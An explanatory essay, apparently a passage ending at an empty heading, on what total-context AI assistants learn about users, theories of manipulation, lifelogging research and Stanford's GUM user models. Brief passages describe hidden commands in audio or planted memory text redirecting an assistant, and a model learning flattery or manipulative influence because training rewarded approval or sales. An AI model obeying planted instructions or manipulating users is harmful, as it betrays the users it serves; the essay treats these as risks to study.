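# What total-context personal assistants learn about their users, and the risk of manipulation

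## What a total-context assistant is, and what counts as manipulation

A total-context assistant is an AI assistant that draws on a continuous record of most of what its user does, sees, says or hears. The record may include screenshots, messages, recorded speech, location, bodily signals such as heart rate, and past conversations with the assistant. Microsoft's Recall, which takes a snapshot of a Windows user's screen every few seconds, and Apple's Siri Recap are commercial steps in this direction, and researchers at Stanford have built models of individual users from screenshots. Such systems could help users without being told what they need, but they also raise the worry that whoever knows a person this well can manipulate them.

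*Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, by the British campaign group Privacy International, follows an invented user named Layla through scenes that could make up one day. She wakes groggy after arguing with a relative the night before and asks for her calendar. The assistant goes through it, asks how she feels after the heated discussion and offers to order her favourite food for lunch. She can't remember allowing the microphone to stay on, but she orders the food. Later she wants a table at a tapas restaurant she read about last week, and leaves the assistant to find the name in her browsing history and invite her book club. While she watches a video, the assistant asks her to confirm a purchase from a site she has never heard of, probably because someone has hidden a command in the sound. Then she signs up for a boxing class, and the assistant lists equipment that fits her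 budget and will arrive by Monday. She wonders whether these are good products or just advertised ones, but she buys because she is short of time.

Suppose instead that the last purchase happens at eleven at night, after a long day, and that the assistant chose the hour because it inferred she would be tired. People disagree about whether this is wrong, which makes it a good test case.

### From record to influence

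Five steps must happen for Layla's record to change what she buys. The first is capture, which records raw data, as when the microphone picks up the argument or the software takes a screenshot. The second is retention, which is how long the system keeps that data or anything derived from it. The third is inference, which draws conclusions that are not explicit in the data, such as that Layla is tired or upset. The stored facts and conclusions about her make up her user model. The fourth is prediction, which estimates what she will do next, and the fifth is influence, which changes what she does.

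Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. A music service may know that someone is playing a list called "depressing songs", and an assistant could combine that with the person's latest text messages and who sent them to infer how the person feels and why. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* gives this example but leaves open whether such inferences would be valid. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica reportedly said it held psychological profiles of some 220 million US voters, but nobody has established how many votes its messages changed, if any.

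The difference between predicting a choice and influencing it is the easiest to miss. Suppose the system correctly estimates a 30% chance that Layla will buy gloves after seeing the offer. If her chance of buying them without the offer was 29%, the offer added only one percentage point. A seller who targets only the most likely buyers will mostly reach people who would have bought without the offer.

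Errors also compound from one step to the next. Suppose four out of five people the system labels tired really are tired, and a late offer raises purchases by four percentage points among them but has no effect on the rest. The average gain across everyone labeled tired is then 3.2 points. An assistant can also influence people without the earlier steps, since a good argument or trick may work on nearly anyone. An experiment in which an AI changes many minds is therefore little evidence about the effect of personal data unless it also tests a version without the data.

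### The case for being known

Ordinary software does only what its user manages to ask for, a real weakness that some people hope a total-context assistant would fix. Someone who sleeps badly after late calls with one client may never notice the pattern or ask about it. An assistant with access to her calendar and sleep record could find it for her. Someone with a long illness may be too worn out to explain it all again. On this view, the record supplies what the request leaves out, and an assistant that forgets everything is like a doctor who meets each patient for the first time at every visit.

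In *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy*, the security technologist Schneier is critical of the idea but describes its promise in strong terms. The assistant would act as an advocate with others and a butler at home, notice moods, and could be a therapist and life coach. He writes that it "will anticipate your needs and work to satisfy them." Some of this already exists. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, counts personalised coaching and faster research into health and money among the real benefits.

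Schneier expects the assistant to act trustworthy without being so, because profit-maximising companies build it, mostly in secret, for their own benefit. He does not dispute that it would be useful, and Privacy International also accepts that an assistant becomes more useful as it gets more access. For example, a shop could use an estimate of when someone is tired to time an offer for eleven at night, and an assistant could use the same estimate to hold the offer back until breakfast.

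### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are easier to recognise. Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means offering someone reasons or incentives that they can weigh and reject. The assistant persuades Layla if it points out that her class starts on Monday and that the gym doesn't lend gloves. Coercion means removing every acceptable alternative, as an assistant would if it locked her out of her calendar until she paid. A coerced person still understands the situation and decides based on that understanding.

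As a working definition, manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement or exploits weaknesses in it, often without the person noticing. It threatens autonomy, the ability to form aims and act on them for reasons the person would endorse if they saw what was influencing them.

That definition is loose because nobody has found a precise one that satisfies everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most theories into three rough families, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and reports problems with all of them. Some philosophers think no list of conditions will ever define manipulation, and legislators have written their own tests. Three of the philosophical accounts lead to different conclusions about Layla's late purchase.

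*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as covert influence over someone's decisions through information technology, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". Influence counts as manipulation only if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Exploiting a weakness is the usual means, and targeting makes it more effective. So the late offer is manipulation if Layla takes it for a helpful reminder about Monday when it was actually timed using an estimate of her tiredness. If she is told plainly on screen why the offer has appeared now, it is not manipulation, even if she still buys.

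Critics object to this result because guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are usually plain to see, yet most people call them manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Klenk adds the case of Zaire, an expert in behavioural advertising who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows what the marketers are doing, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulation if the target happens to discover it. The remedy would then be to train the public to spot tricks, which places too little responsibility on the people who use them.

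Defenders reply that someone who sees the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration. If she gives in, she has acted on a bad reason, and if she could not resist, the pressure was coercion. This reply doesn't account well for a tired person, who may see the pressure clearly but lack the energy to do much about it.

Tiredness is easier to handle on the second account. Noggle (1996), in *MANIPULATIVE ACTIONS*, argues that lies, temptation and playing on emotions are all attempts to push a person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from the norms that govern them. Beliefs should be true, and a person's attention should go to the relevant ones. Desires should follow what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and make the important things stand out. In one of his examples, Jill is anxious about lay-offs at work. Without needing to say anything false,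 her partner Jack brings the subject up while they are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, because Jill is easier to bully when she is anxious.

Noggle judges the act by the influencer's own view of what would be right for the other person. If the designers of the late offer expect tired people to want things they would not think worth the money in the morning, they are manipulating Layla, even with a notice on the screen. If they sincerely believe she needs the gloves and tends to forget when she is tired, they are giving her advice, even if they are mistaken. Noggle accepts the awkward consequence that a sincere advertiser does not manipulate, just as a sincere flat-earther does not lie. Other philosophers avoid this consequence by judging the influence against the facts or the target's own interests.

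Noggle later widened the theory to cover pressure. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) sets out the main elements of a view he had defended in a book the year before, that a manipulator gets someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or feeling, or a choice against her own better judgement. Late-night shopping seems similar to the second kind. Michael Cholbi, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, had already suggested that manipulators can exploit people whose resistance to temptation has worn down. But psychologists dispute the effect he relied on, ego depletion, and large replications have found little trace of it. Experiments would have to establish whether tired people are easier to sell to.

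Klenk looks at why the influencer chose the method. He says someone manipulates if they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method shows that person any reasons there may be for it. He suggests testing a meditation app's notifications by asking whether the designers would have chosen the message even if it gave users no insight into why they might meditate. If they only wanted people to open the app more often, the message is manipulative. By this test, Layla's late offer is manipulative if the system picked eleven o'clock because sales are higher then, even if the gloves are a good buy and the system discloses everything on screen.

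The drawback of this test is that much ordinary selling also fails it, as does a parent who uses whatever works to get a small child into a coat. Klenk accepts this because he uses "manipulation" neutrally and treats whether a given case is wrong as a separate question. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he replaces his earlier label, "carelessness", with "indifference", because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators when many are careful schemers.

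The accounts differ most when no person chose the sending time. Suppose software tries many times and keeps whichever sells most, which for people like Layla is eleven at night. Nobody at the company knows that tiredness explains the result, and nobody set out to hide anything, so it is unclear whether this is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. It is not manipulation by Noggle's 1996 standard, since nobody is trying to lead her astray. It very likely is by Klenk's, because the company wanted the sale and used sales figures to set the hour, regardless of what the message showed her. This may well be the ordinary case for assistants that learn from results, which is a good reason to keep Klenk's test even if it seems too broad elsewhere.

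*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2025) approaches the subject as a research agenda for design. The choice among the three accounts matters to engineers because each points to a different repair. If the fault is that the influence is hidden, the assistant should disclose how it picked the moment. On Noggle's view, designers should examine what the company believed about its users. On Klenk's, someone has to change what the system is optimising.

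### Who might be manipulating

The most obvious potential manipulator is the provider, which runs the assistant, sets its defaults and decides what counts as success. Privacy International points out that Google and Meta make their money through advertising and Amazon through placement in its marketplace, and it expects advertising to be central to these assistants too. An advertiser is a separate party with its own aims. It might pay to appear in the list of boxing gloves, or to have its product suggested at a particular hour, without ever seeing Layla's record.

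An outsider can influence the assistant without having a contract with anyone. The command in the soundtrack of Layla's video came from an outsider, and a playlist name could have the same effect if the assistant reads it as an instruction. Planted text is worse when it gets into the assistant's memory, because it can affect conversations weeks later, when nothing suspicious is on the screen.

The last candidate is the model itself. If training rewards approval, long sessions or sales, the model may learn ways of influencing users that no one asked for or noticed. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the account. Noggle's requires an intention to lead someone astray, and attributing one to a model is contentious. Klenk's explanation of why people share fake news suggests an easier approach, because it appeals to the function of sharing, which is often to show which group the sharer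 belongs to. A model's flattery could likewise have the function of winning approval, because training selected for approval. In his earlier paper, Klenk went further and doubted that machines could grasp what a reason for something is, which would make it hard for them to influence anyone without manipulation. He wrote that before chatbots were widely used, and the doubt looks weaker now that models construct long and correct arguments, though a model that can give reasons may still have learned to say whatever training rewarded.

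It matters which of the four is at work, because a defence against one may do nothing about another. A ban on advertising doesn't change the model's habits. Encryption may stop a thief from reading the assistant's memory, but the provider already has access to it.

### Contextual integrity

A total record also raises privacy concerns. Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the hidden-influence account, is also known for a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. A full description of a flow includes who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence or for sale. For example, a doctor who learns of a patient's drinking problem may tell a specialist, but giving the same information to the patient's employer would break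 the norms of medical care because the employer is the wrong recipient.

Layla's quarrel at home fits the pattern, even though it need not be secret and she might tell a friend about it herself. When an assistant uses the argument the next morning to prompt her to order lunch, the information has moved from one setting to another under rules that neither she nor her relative agreed to, and the relative was never asked. Phones currently keep much of this material in separate stores, which Privacy International calls buckets, and an assistant is more useful the more of them it can access. Combining the material therefore makes the record valuable but also strains the norms.

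The theory works best where customs are settled, and there is no settled custom for a device that is present in every setting at once. Customs can also be bad. And information that flows properly can still be used to manipulate people, since a shop could use its own sales records alone to time offers for when customers are tired.

### How to read an effect size

Claims about influence depend on how large a difference an experiment found, which researchers report in two main ways. One is percentage points, which suit measures of whether people do something. If 10% of one group buy the gloves and 12% of the other do, the difference is two percentage points, or one extra buyer in every fifty people. A company may prefer to call this a 20% increase, which is also true but sounds much bigger.

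For outcomes on a scale, such as agreement from 0 to 100, researchers often divide the difference between the two group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result is Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average with the treatment − average without it) / standard deviation

If a message moves average agreement from 50 to 55 and the standard deviation is 25, *d* is 0.2. The average person who saw the message then agrees more than about 58% of those who did not. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but these labels don't indicate whether an effect matters. The five points measure how far average opinion moved on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

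The two measures can give very different impressions of the same result. If an offer lifts purchases from 2% to 3%, sales have risen by half, but the difference is one percentage point and *d* is only about 0.07. That barely changes Layla's chance of buying, but it gives a company with a hundred million users a million more sales. An average rise of one point might also reflect a small effect on everyone or a large effect on a few people who were exhausted that night, and only a breakdown by person or state of mind would show which.

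## Recording a life before language models: MyLifeBits, SenseCam and phone sensing

Gordon Bell, a computer engineer at Microsoft Research, spent much of the 2000s trying to keep a digital copy of everything in his life. He began by scanning his papers so he could get rid of the originals. In late 2001 he and his colleagues Jim Gemmell and Roger Lueder turned this into a software project called MyLifeBits, which went on to record the web pages he visited, his instant messages, his radio and television use, and his mouse and keyboard activity. It could also record phone calls, although Bell mentioned only a few in *MyLifeBits*, a talk about the project.

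*MyLifeBits* (Gemmell, Bell and Lueder, 2006) reports that the archive held 245,371 items in November 2005, taking up 107.6 gigabytes. The text of the 97,271 emails took up only 0.3 gigabytes, while the 1,303 videos took up 61.3. The archive also held about 71,000 web pages and 44,000 pictures.

### How the archive worked, and why Bell stopped

MyLifeBits was modeled on the memex, a desk that the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined in 1945. It would store all of a person's books, records and letters and connect them by trails of association, as thoughts are connected. Bell's team tried to get the same result from an ordinary SQL database, which keeps information in tables that a program can search and combine. The database held 25 types of item, all with about 20 standard attributes, such as the date. Some types had many more, and a contact had another 62, including a birthday.

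The database linked some items explicitly, such as a photograph and the person in it. It linked others only by time, since a photograph and a satellite location reading from the same minute probably belong together. In *Passive Capture and Ensuing Issues for a Personal Lifetime Store*, Gemmell, Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who looked at a house on the web while on the phone to an estate agent. Months later she can't think of any useful search words, but she remembers the agent. She finds the agent's calls in the log, picks the right one and sees which page was open at the time.

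Bell's team found things this way. They traced a tile from an old home renovation through the contractor's invoice, and Bell gave his doctor a sketch of his first heart bypass before a later operation. When one of them lost four months of saved web pages in a disk failure, he compared it to having his memories taken away. But they never searched for most of the collection, because they had forgotten it was there. The screensaver showed random old photographs and clips, and both the 2006 article and Bell's talk call it the "killer app".

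Finding anything else took preparation. Bell's team had started by naming more than 30,000 items by hand and sorting them into about 1,500 folders. Full-text search helped find documents but not unlabelled photographs, and even with better tools the user still had to organize the files. By 2016 Bell had given up wearing a camera. He told the columnist Mike Elgan, in CIO's *Lifelogging is dead (for now)* (2016), that the project "wasn't something that was bringing a lot of value to my life". He said that the data were hard to manage and use, and that the smartphone had become a kind of memex anyway.

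### The SenseCam

The camera was a SenseCam, which Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England, first built in 2003 as a "black box" for people, like an aircraft's flight recorder. It hung round the neck and had a fish-eye lens and no viewfinder. By default it took a picture every 30 seconds, and an extra one whenever the light changed sharply (Hodges, Berry and Wood, *SenseCam*, 2011). If the camera was still, an infrared sensor also triggered a picture when it detected the body heat of someone passing in front.

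The light trigger was a simple way to detect that the wearer had entered a new room, because brightness usually changes at a doorway. Gemmell and colleagues write that in the first prototype, the light had to double or halve within a second to trigger a picture. About half of the pictures triggered by movement were blurred. The designers then made the camera wait after each trigger until it was turning by less than 20 degrees a second, and the share of blurred pictures fell below a tenth.

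A privacy button stopped the pictures for about four minutes, but only the wearer could press it. The designers hoped that low-resolution snapshots every half minute would worry people less than continuous filming, and they acknowledged that many of the people photographed probably didn't know about the camera. The same problem arises with Layla's relative, whose side of the quarrel the microphone recorded.

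### Whether the pictures helped people remember

The best-known evidence comes from one patient, a 63-year-old woman known as Mrs B. Limbic encephalitis, an inflammation deep in the brain, had left her unable to remember even important events after a week. For *SenseCam* (2006), Hodges, Williams and colleagues asked her to wear the camera at nine such events over three months. Her husband wrote down the main points of each, such as a ferry trip or a light lunch. About every two days, he asked what she remembered, counted the points she got right, and then went through the pictures with her.

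Her recall of an event nearly tripled over two weeks, on average. At the final test, three months after she last saw the pictures, she still remembered 76% of the points, although the events were up to 11 months old. Her husband also kept a detailed written diary of three other events. She remembered those events while they kept reading it together, but had forgotten them after a month's break.

These results are striking, but they come from a single patient, and her husband chose the points and ran and scored the tests. She may also have learned the pictures rather than the events. Chow and Rissman (2017), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms of real-world autobiographical memory retrieval*, say even a later brain scan could not rule this out. But Mrs B mentioned things no photograph could have shown her, such as someone having been rude or the food not tasting nice.

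The benefit looks smaller for people with ordinary memories. In *Do Life-Logging Technologies Support Memory for the Past?*, Sellen, Fogg and colleagues (2007) had 19 students wear the camera for eight hours on each of two days. The camera automatically took an average of 643 pictures a day, and the students took others by pressing a button. The researchers tested the students after about 3 and 10 days, and retested ten of them after four months. In each test, a student wrote down what had happened during half a day, looked at ten pictures and then added anything else that came to mind. For comparison, the students did the same for days without the camera, using ten pictures from another student.

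The researchers distinguished remembering an event, which meant the student could relive it, from knowing, which meant the student only worked out that it must have happened. Students' own pictures helped with both. They remembered more additional events after seeing their own pictures than after seeing someone else's, and pictures taken automatically helped more than those they had chosen to take. The number of events the pictures helped them remember seemed to fall as the weeks passed, though the trend was not statistically significant. Their ability to work out what must have happened held steady over the four months.

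One flaw in the study is that students remembered more about the camera days even before they had looked at any pictures, perhaps because wearing an odd device made those days stand out. Another is that the four-month test reused pictures the students had already seen.

Finley, Brewer and Benjamin (2011), in *The effects of end-of-day picture review*, focused more on the review itself. Undergraduates wore the camera for five days in a row, and on two of the five nights they watched a random selection of that day's pictures. The researchers tested them one, three and eight weeks later. Students gave higher recognition ratings to pictures from the days they had reviewed, and they wrote more when describing what had happened with those pictures as prompts. These were the two most informative of six measures. Pictures triggered by the sensors did about as well as pictures taken at fixed intervals.

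Other experiments found less benefit to memory. *A critical review of the effects of wearable cameras on memory*, by Silva, Pinho and colleagues, covers 25 studies. Eleven described single cases, and most of the group studies had fewer than 20 people. In one of the larger experiments, reviewing pictures straight after a walk did not help people remember unusual actions from the walk a week later. Silva and colleagues object that nobody saw the pictures again during the test, when a memory aid would be most useful. They also describe a healthy man who had worn a SenseCam every day for two and a half years and collected 2,579,455 images. When shown 50 random events from his life, he recollected only 14% of them.

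Reviewing a day can also change what a person remembers of it. In an experiment described by Chow and Rissman, museum visitors later looked at pictures from their own tour, some followed by a picture of an exhibit they had never seen. Two days later, they were more likely to say they had visited the unseen exhibits they had been shown. In *Towards Augmented Human Memory* (Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward, 2018), people toured a campus, then practised recalling half of the objects from some of the locations. They remembered those objects better, but remembered the other objects in the same locations less well. An assistant that chooses which moments of Layla's day to replay could therefore influence what she remembers, even if every picture is genuine. Neither experiment tested an assistant or tried to change anyone's choices.

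### The critique of total capture

Abigail Sellen, who led the study of 19 students, later became more sceptical of the whole field. In *Beyond Total Capture* (2010), she and Steve Whittaker argue that designers had concentrated on recording more and had rarely asked what people use memory for. They list five purposes: reliving an experience, reminiscing, finding specific information, reflecting on past behaviour, and remembering to do things. These need different tools. Remembering to take a pill, for example, matters a great deal in daily life, but a camera that records the past does little to help with it.

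Sellen and Whittaker also point out that few people other than researchers used these systems, and that a bigger collection can be harder to use. In research by Whittaker, parents failed to find almost 40% of the family photographs he asked them to look for. They recommend capturing selectively, where human memory is weak, and treating pictures as cues for memory rather than a substitute for it. However, they treat the fading power of the pictures in the 2007 experiment as a finding, when the original paper had called it a conjecture.

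The enthusiasts had argued four years earlier that it was safest to keep every bill and web page, because nobody can know in advance which ones they will need. Extra data can also make searching easier, because someone who has forgotten a document's name may remember that it was a hot day or that they were in Boston. Gemmell and colleagues wrote, "We never regret capturing; but we often regret not capturing more." They argued that storage was nearly free and that software could filter out the dull parts later.

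The critics had the stronger argument at the time. Storage was cheap, but the archive took up too much of the user's time, and Bell's own experience supports them. Their argument depended on the state of the software, however, and concerned only how useful the archive was to its owner. Someone who wants to predict a person's behaviour doesn't need to find the right photograph, and may be able to do it from thousands of dull entries that each contain almost no information.

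### Personality from likes and phone logs

Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell tested this idea in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). Their 86,220 volunteers had filled in a 100-question personality test and shared their Facebook likes, the pages and products they had publicly approved of. The test measured five broad traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers trained a statistical model on the likes and test answers of some volunteers, then used it to predict the traits of others from their likes. For some volunteers, a Facebook friend also filled in a ten-question form about them.

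The model's predictions correlated with the volunteers' own answers at 0.56 on average, while the friends' judgements correlated with them at 0.49. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. With ten likes the model did better than a work colleague, with 70 better than a friend or housemate, and with 150 better than a family member. It needed about 300 to do better than a husband or wife.

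The comparison favored the model, which had trained on thousands of answers to the test it was predicting, while the friends had no training and filled in a much shorter form. Both were scored against people's descriptions of themselves, so a friend who saw through someone's flattering view of himself would lose marks. The result therefore falls short of proving that computers know people better than their friends do, which is what it became famous for. Still, it is remarkable that a list of likes carried so much information, since people don't click on a band's page in order to reveal how anxious they are.

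Phone logs look even less personal. In *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Stachl and colleagues (2020) installed a logging app on the phones of 624 volunteers for 30 days and collected about 25 million events. The app recorded which apps people opened, when they called or wrote to someone, what music they played, where they went and when the phone was active at night. It did not use the text of their messages. The typical correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.37 for broad personality traits and 0.40 for narrower ones, such as sociability or love of order. Agreeableness was the only broad trait the model could not predict.

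### What a correlation of 0.4 says about one person

Suppose a test of extraversion has an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with scores following the usual bell curve. A model that reads phone logs correlates with the test at 0.4. Layla's log places her one standard deviation above the average user, so the best estimate of her score is

50 + 0.4 × 10 = 54

The uncertainty around that estimate is still large. The standard deviation of the remaining error is

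10 × √(1 − 0.4²) ≈ 9.2

About 95% of people with a log like Layla's would therefore score between 36 and 72, compared with about 30 to 70 without the log. A month of data has narrowed the range by less than a tenth and raised the chance that she is more extraverted than average from 50% to about 67%. It would be reckless to refuse her a job or tell her confidently what she is like on this basis.

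The same model can be much more useful to a company with a million users. Suppose the company wants to reach the most extraverted tenth and picks the 100,000 users with the highest predicted extraversion. About 27,000 of them will actually be in the top tenth, compared with 10,000 if it had picked at random. The other 73,000 will be wrong picks, but sending each of them a message costs almost nothing, so the company can still profit if extraverts do respond better.

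The gap in the comparison with friends also looks smaller when expressed as how often a judge would correctly pick the more extraverted of two random users. A judge with a correlation of 0.49 would be right about 66% of the time, and one with 0.56 about 69% of the time. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63%, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

These numbers don't show whether advertisements matched to such estimates sell more. A trait also differs from a passing state such as tiredness. A shop can't tell whether Layla is tired at eleven tonight from knowing that she is a little more anxious than most people, but it might be able to tell from a log showing that she was up until three the night before.

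### A week in AI glasses

Likes and phone logs suited statistical models because they were already lists of simple events. Pictures and speech were much harder to use. *Lifelog Retrieval From Daily Digital Data*, a 2022 review, still describes processing so much material as the main challenge for visual records. The software for viewing SenseCam pictures showed at most about twelve a second, so the man with 2.58 million images would have needed about 60 hours to see them all once, not counting any time spent taking notes.

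Models that take in video, sound and text together can now do much of that work. *EgoLife* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes six people who shared a house for a week while wearing Meta's Aria glasses. The glasses recorded about 300 hours of what they saw and heard as they cooked, shopped, played music and planned a party. The researchers then wrote about 3,000 multiple-choice questions that a useful assistant should be able to answer, many of which depend on something that happened hours or days earlier.

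The questions fall into five groups. Some are about objects, such as where something was or what it cost, and some are about past events, such as which song people mentioned first after deciding to dance. Others are about tasks, such as which of the things the housemates had talked about buying are not yet in the trolley. Answering these comes close to helping people remember to do things, the purpose Sellen and Whittaker thought lifelogs served worst. The last two groups are about habits, such as what a person usually does while drinking coffee, and relationships, such as who usually joins in when a housemate plays the guitar. The answers to these may not be visible in any single moment of the recording and are inferences about the wearer, and often about other people.

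A week of video was too long for the models of the time to process at once, so the researchers built a system in two parts. One part described the recording one short clip at a time. The other condensed these descriptions into hourly and daily summaries, and searched from the day down to the right clip to answer a question. The best systems in the original tests got a little over a third of the questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing.

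The score improved quickly. *Agentic Very Long Video Understanding* (Rege and colleagues, January 2026) reports 57.5% on the same questions. Their system turns the recording into a map of people, places and objects and how they relate over time. A language model then searches the map, the images and the speech in several steps. The map resembles Bell's database of typed links, except that software now fills it in. The score is still well short of reliable, but general models have advanced a good deal since January 2026 and may now score higher. The test covers only one household for one week, and all six people had agreed to the recording.

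In CIO's column on Bell, Elgan predicted that people would take up lifelogging once artificial intelligence organised the data for them and they could ask an assistant for the name of that restaurant in London. He was right that organising the data was the obstacle. For two decades, the work of reading an archive limited its value to the owner, but it also gave some protection because hardly anyone else would go through the recordings either. Models that can read the recordings remove both the difficulty and the protection. They also work on old material, so a person who kept ten years of pictures because nobody would ever go through them can no longer rely on that assumption.

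## Stanford's user models that read the whole screen

Three linked projects at Stanford University use models of this kind to learn about people from their computer and phone screens. The first, from 2025, writes statements about the user, such as what they are working on and what worries them. The second infers the motives behind the user's behaviour, and the third predicts the user's next actions. Stanford computer scientists Michael Bernstein and Diyi Yang worked on all three.

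Microsoft tried a simpler version in the 1990s. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes software that watched people use Excel and estimated which of about 40 problems they were having. A cut-down version became the Office Assistant in Office 97. Experts had to choose the clues by hand, such as a user searching several menus, selecting the whole spreadsheet and then pausing. The Stanford systems instead send screenshots to a general-purpose model, which infers what the user is doing.

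### From a wedding invitation to a suit

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called a General User Model, or GUM. It can use screenshots, notifications or any other data a model can read. In the main version, the software takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks. A model that handles both images and text then transcribes the screen and describes what the user did. A second language model turns this into propositions, short statements about the user in plain English, and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1.

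Suppose a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen. GUM gives a confidence of 1.0 to the proposition that the user is invited, because the invitation states it, and 0.4 to the proposition that the user needs to buy or rent a suit, because that is a guess. It stores its reasoning and the original observations with each proposition, so the user can check where a guess came from.

Each proposition also gets a decay score, which estimates how quickly it will go out of date. Someone remains a PhD student for years but may fix a software bug in an afternoon. When GUM searches its store, it multiplies the relevance of each proposition by

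exp(−2 × decay × age in days)

With a decay score of 0.1, a week-old proposition keeps about a quarter of its weight, and with a score of 0.6 it keeps almost none. (The paper's examples don't fit this formula, because the PhD has a score of 1.0 and the bug 0.6, which would make the PhD fade faster.) Decay affects only the search, and the old proposition stays in the store.

When a new proposition arrives, GUM retrieves older ones that may be related. A keyword search favours recent and varied results, and a language model then sorts these into identical, similar and unrelated. For a proposition about the wedding, the search might find that the user owns no formal clothes and lives on a student budget.

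In the last step, revision, the model rewrites old propositions to account for new ones and changes their confidence. In one example, GUM had recorded that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10. It then recorded, also with a confidence of 6, that the user had sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The revised proposition was that ice cream recipes regularly distracted the user, with a confidence of 10, although neither original proposition had described the recipes as a distraction. If later evidence reduces a proposition's confidence to zero, GUM hides it from ordinary searches but does not delete it.

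Shaikh and colleagues also built an assistant called Gumbo, which uses these propositions to offer help without being asked. It has to decide whether a suggestion is worth an interruption. The language model estimates the probability *p* that the user will value the suggestion, the benefit *B* if they do, the cost *F* of a needless interruption and the cost *M* of missing a chance to help. Gumbo interrupts if

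*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > −*p* × *M*

which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*B* + *F* + *M*). If the benefit is 6 and each of the costs is 3, it interrupts whenever *p* is above 25%.

After seeing a real wedding invitation, Gumbo found the paper's first author a place to rent a suit within budget. It would not have ordered the suit, because its designers did not let it take actions it couldn't undo. The rule for interrupting depends entirely on what the model counts as a benefit, *B*, so a shop could use the same rule with its own profit as *B*.

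### How accurate the propositions were

In the first evaluation, 18 people each gave GUM their last 200 emails and then judged whether its propositions about them were true. On average, they judged 76.15% to be true, and all of those with the highest confidence. But two simpler versions, which could not search for related propositions, scored 74% and 73%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the language model rather than the steps built around it. When participants compared the three versions directly, the full version won 62% of the time, against 46% and 42% for the others.

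Shaikh and colleagues also describe the confidence scores as well calibrated, which would mean about 70% of the propositions with a confidence of 0.7 are true. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower scores are better. GUM scored 0.17 on the emails, but a system that gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18.

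In the second evaluation, GUM's Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a system would get by always saying 50%. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which the researchers consider safer than overconfidence. But it also makes a low confidence score weak evidence that a guess is wrong. In the email study, the propositions that people found uncomfortably accurate often had low confidence scores.

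In that second evaluation, five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, and it made no suggestions on the first day. The participants judged 79% of a sample of propositions to be true and rated a quarter of the suggestions strong or excellent. About a fifth of the suggestions were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry them out. Gumbo gave one participant a plan for moving house that accounted for the budget, the moving date and the roommate, even though half of the conversation with the roommate wasn't in English.

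Some propositions were more candid than some participants liked. GUM inferred that one participant was unhappy at work, that another was struggling to fix bugs, and that a third might be feeling stressed by unread emails. All three agreed. One participant found such statements judgemental, while the one with the unread emails felt validated. Another wanted to hide any statement about their abilities, even a true one. The researchers had instructed the model to be truthful, and they point out that an assistant may need an honest assessment to identify where someone needs help.

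The five participants were all acquaintances of the researchers or friends of acquaintances, and one said they would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the person who made it. Another worried about the recording for a day and then stopped caring. Two wanted to keep using the system after the study. Five people are too few to show how the public would react, but some of them got used to the recording quickly.

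### The privacy audit

Before an observation can become a proposition, GUM checks whether the user would want it recorded. This audit uses Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. If a professor types a bank password, for example, the audit searches what GUM has already recorded about him and might find that he discusses money only with his wife. A language model then assesses whether the password is new information, what type it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it and whether it should be passed on. Based on this assessment, the audit blocks the password from being recorded.

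Participants in the email study flagged seven of 180 propositions, about 4%, as violations of their privacy. At that rate, a system that writes propositions all day would soon produce many violations. Two of the seven came from one participant, who was surprised to see GUM name some of their friends. Three came from another, whose GUM had treated the contents of a phishing email as the user's own interests. The researchers warn that attackers could deliberately plant false information this way, and that it would then reach every application that relied on the model.

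The audit made a more basic mistake during the five-day study. One participant had looked at sensitive topics and discussed them with other people, so the audit allowed GUM to record those topics too. But someone who tells a friend something may not want software to store it, and contextual integrity is meant to capture that difference. The participant wanted stricter rules and a way to check the audit's decisions. The friends whose names appeared had no say, because the audit is based only on the user's expectations.

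Even when the audit works, a model has to read the password to block it. The audit therefore limits what GUM keeps and infers, but not what it captures, and the user still has to trust whoever runs the model. Shaikh and colleagues list persuasion, advertising and surveillance among the risks, and recommend running GUM on the user's own computer or private servers. In their own studies, they ran it on servers they managed.

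### Inferring why people do things

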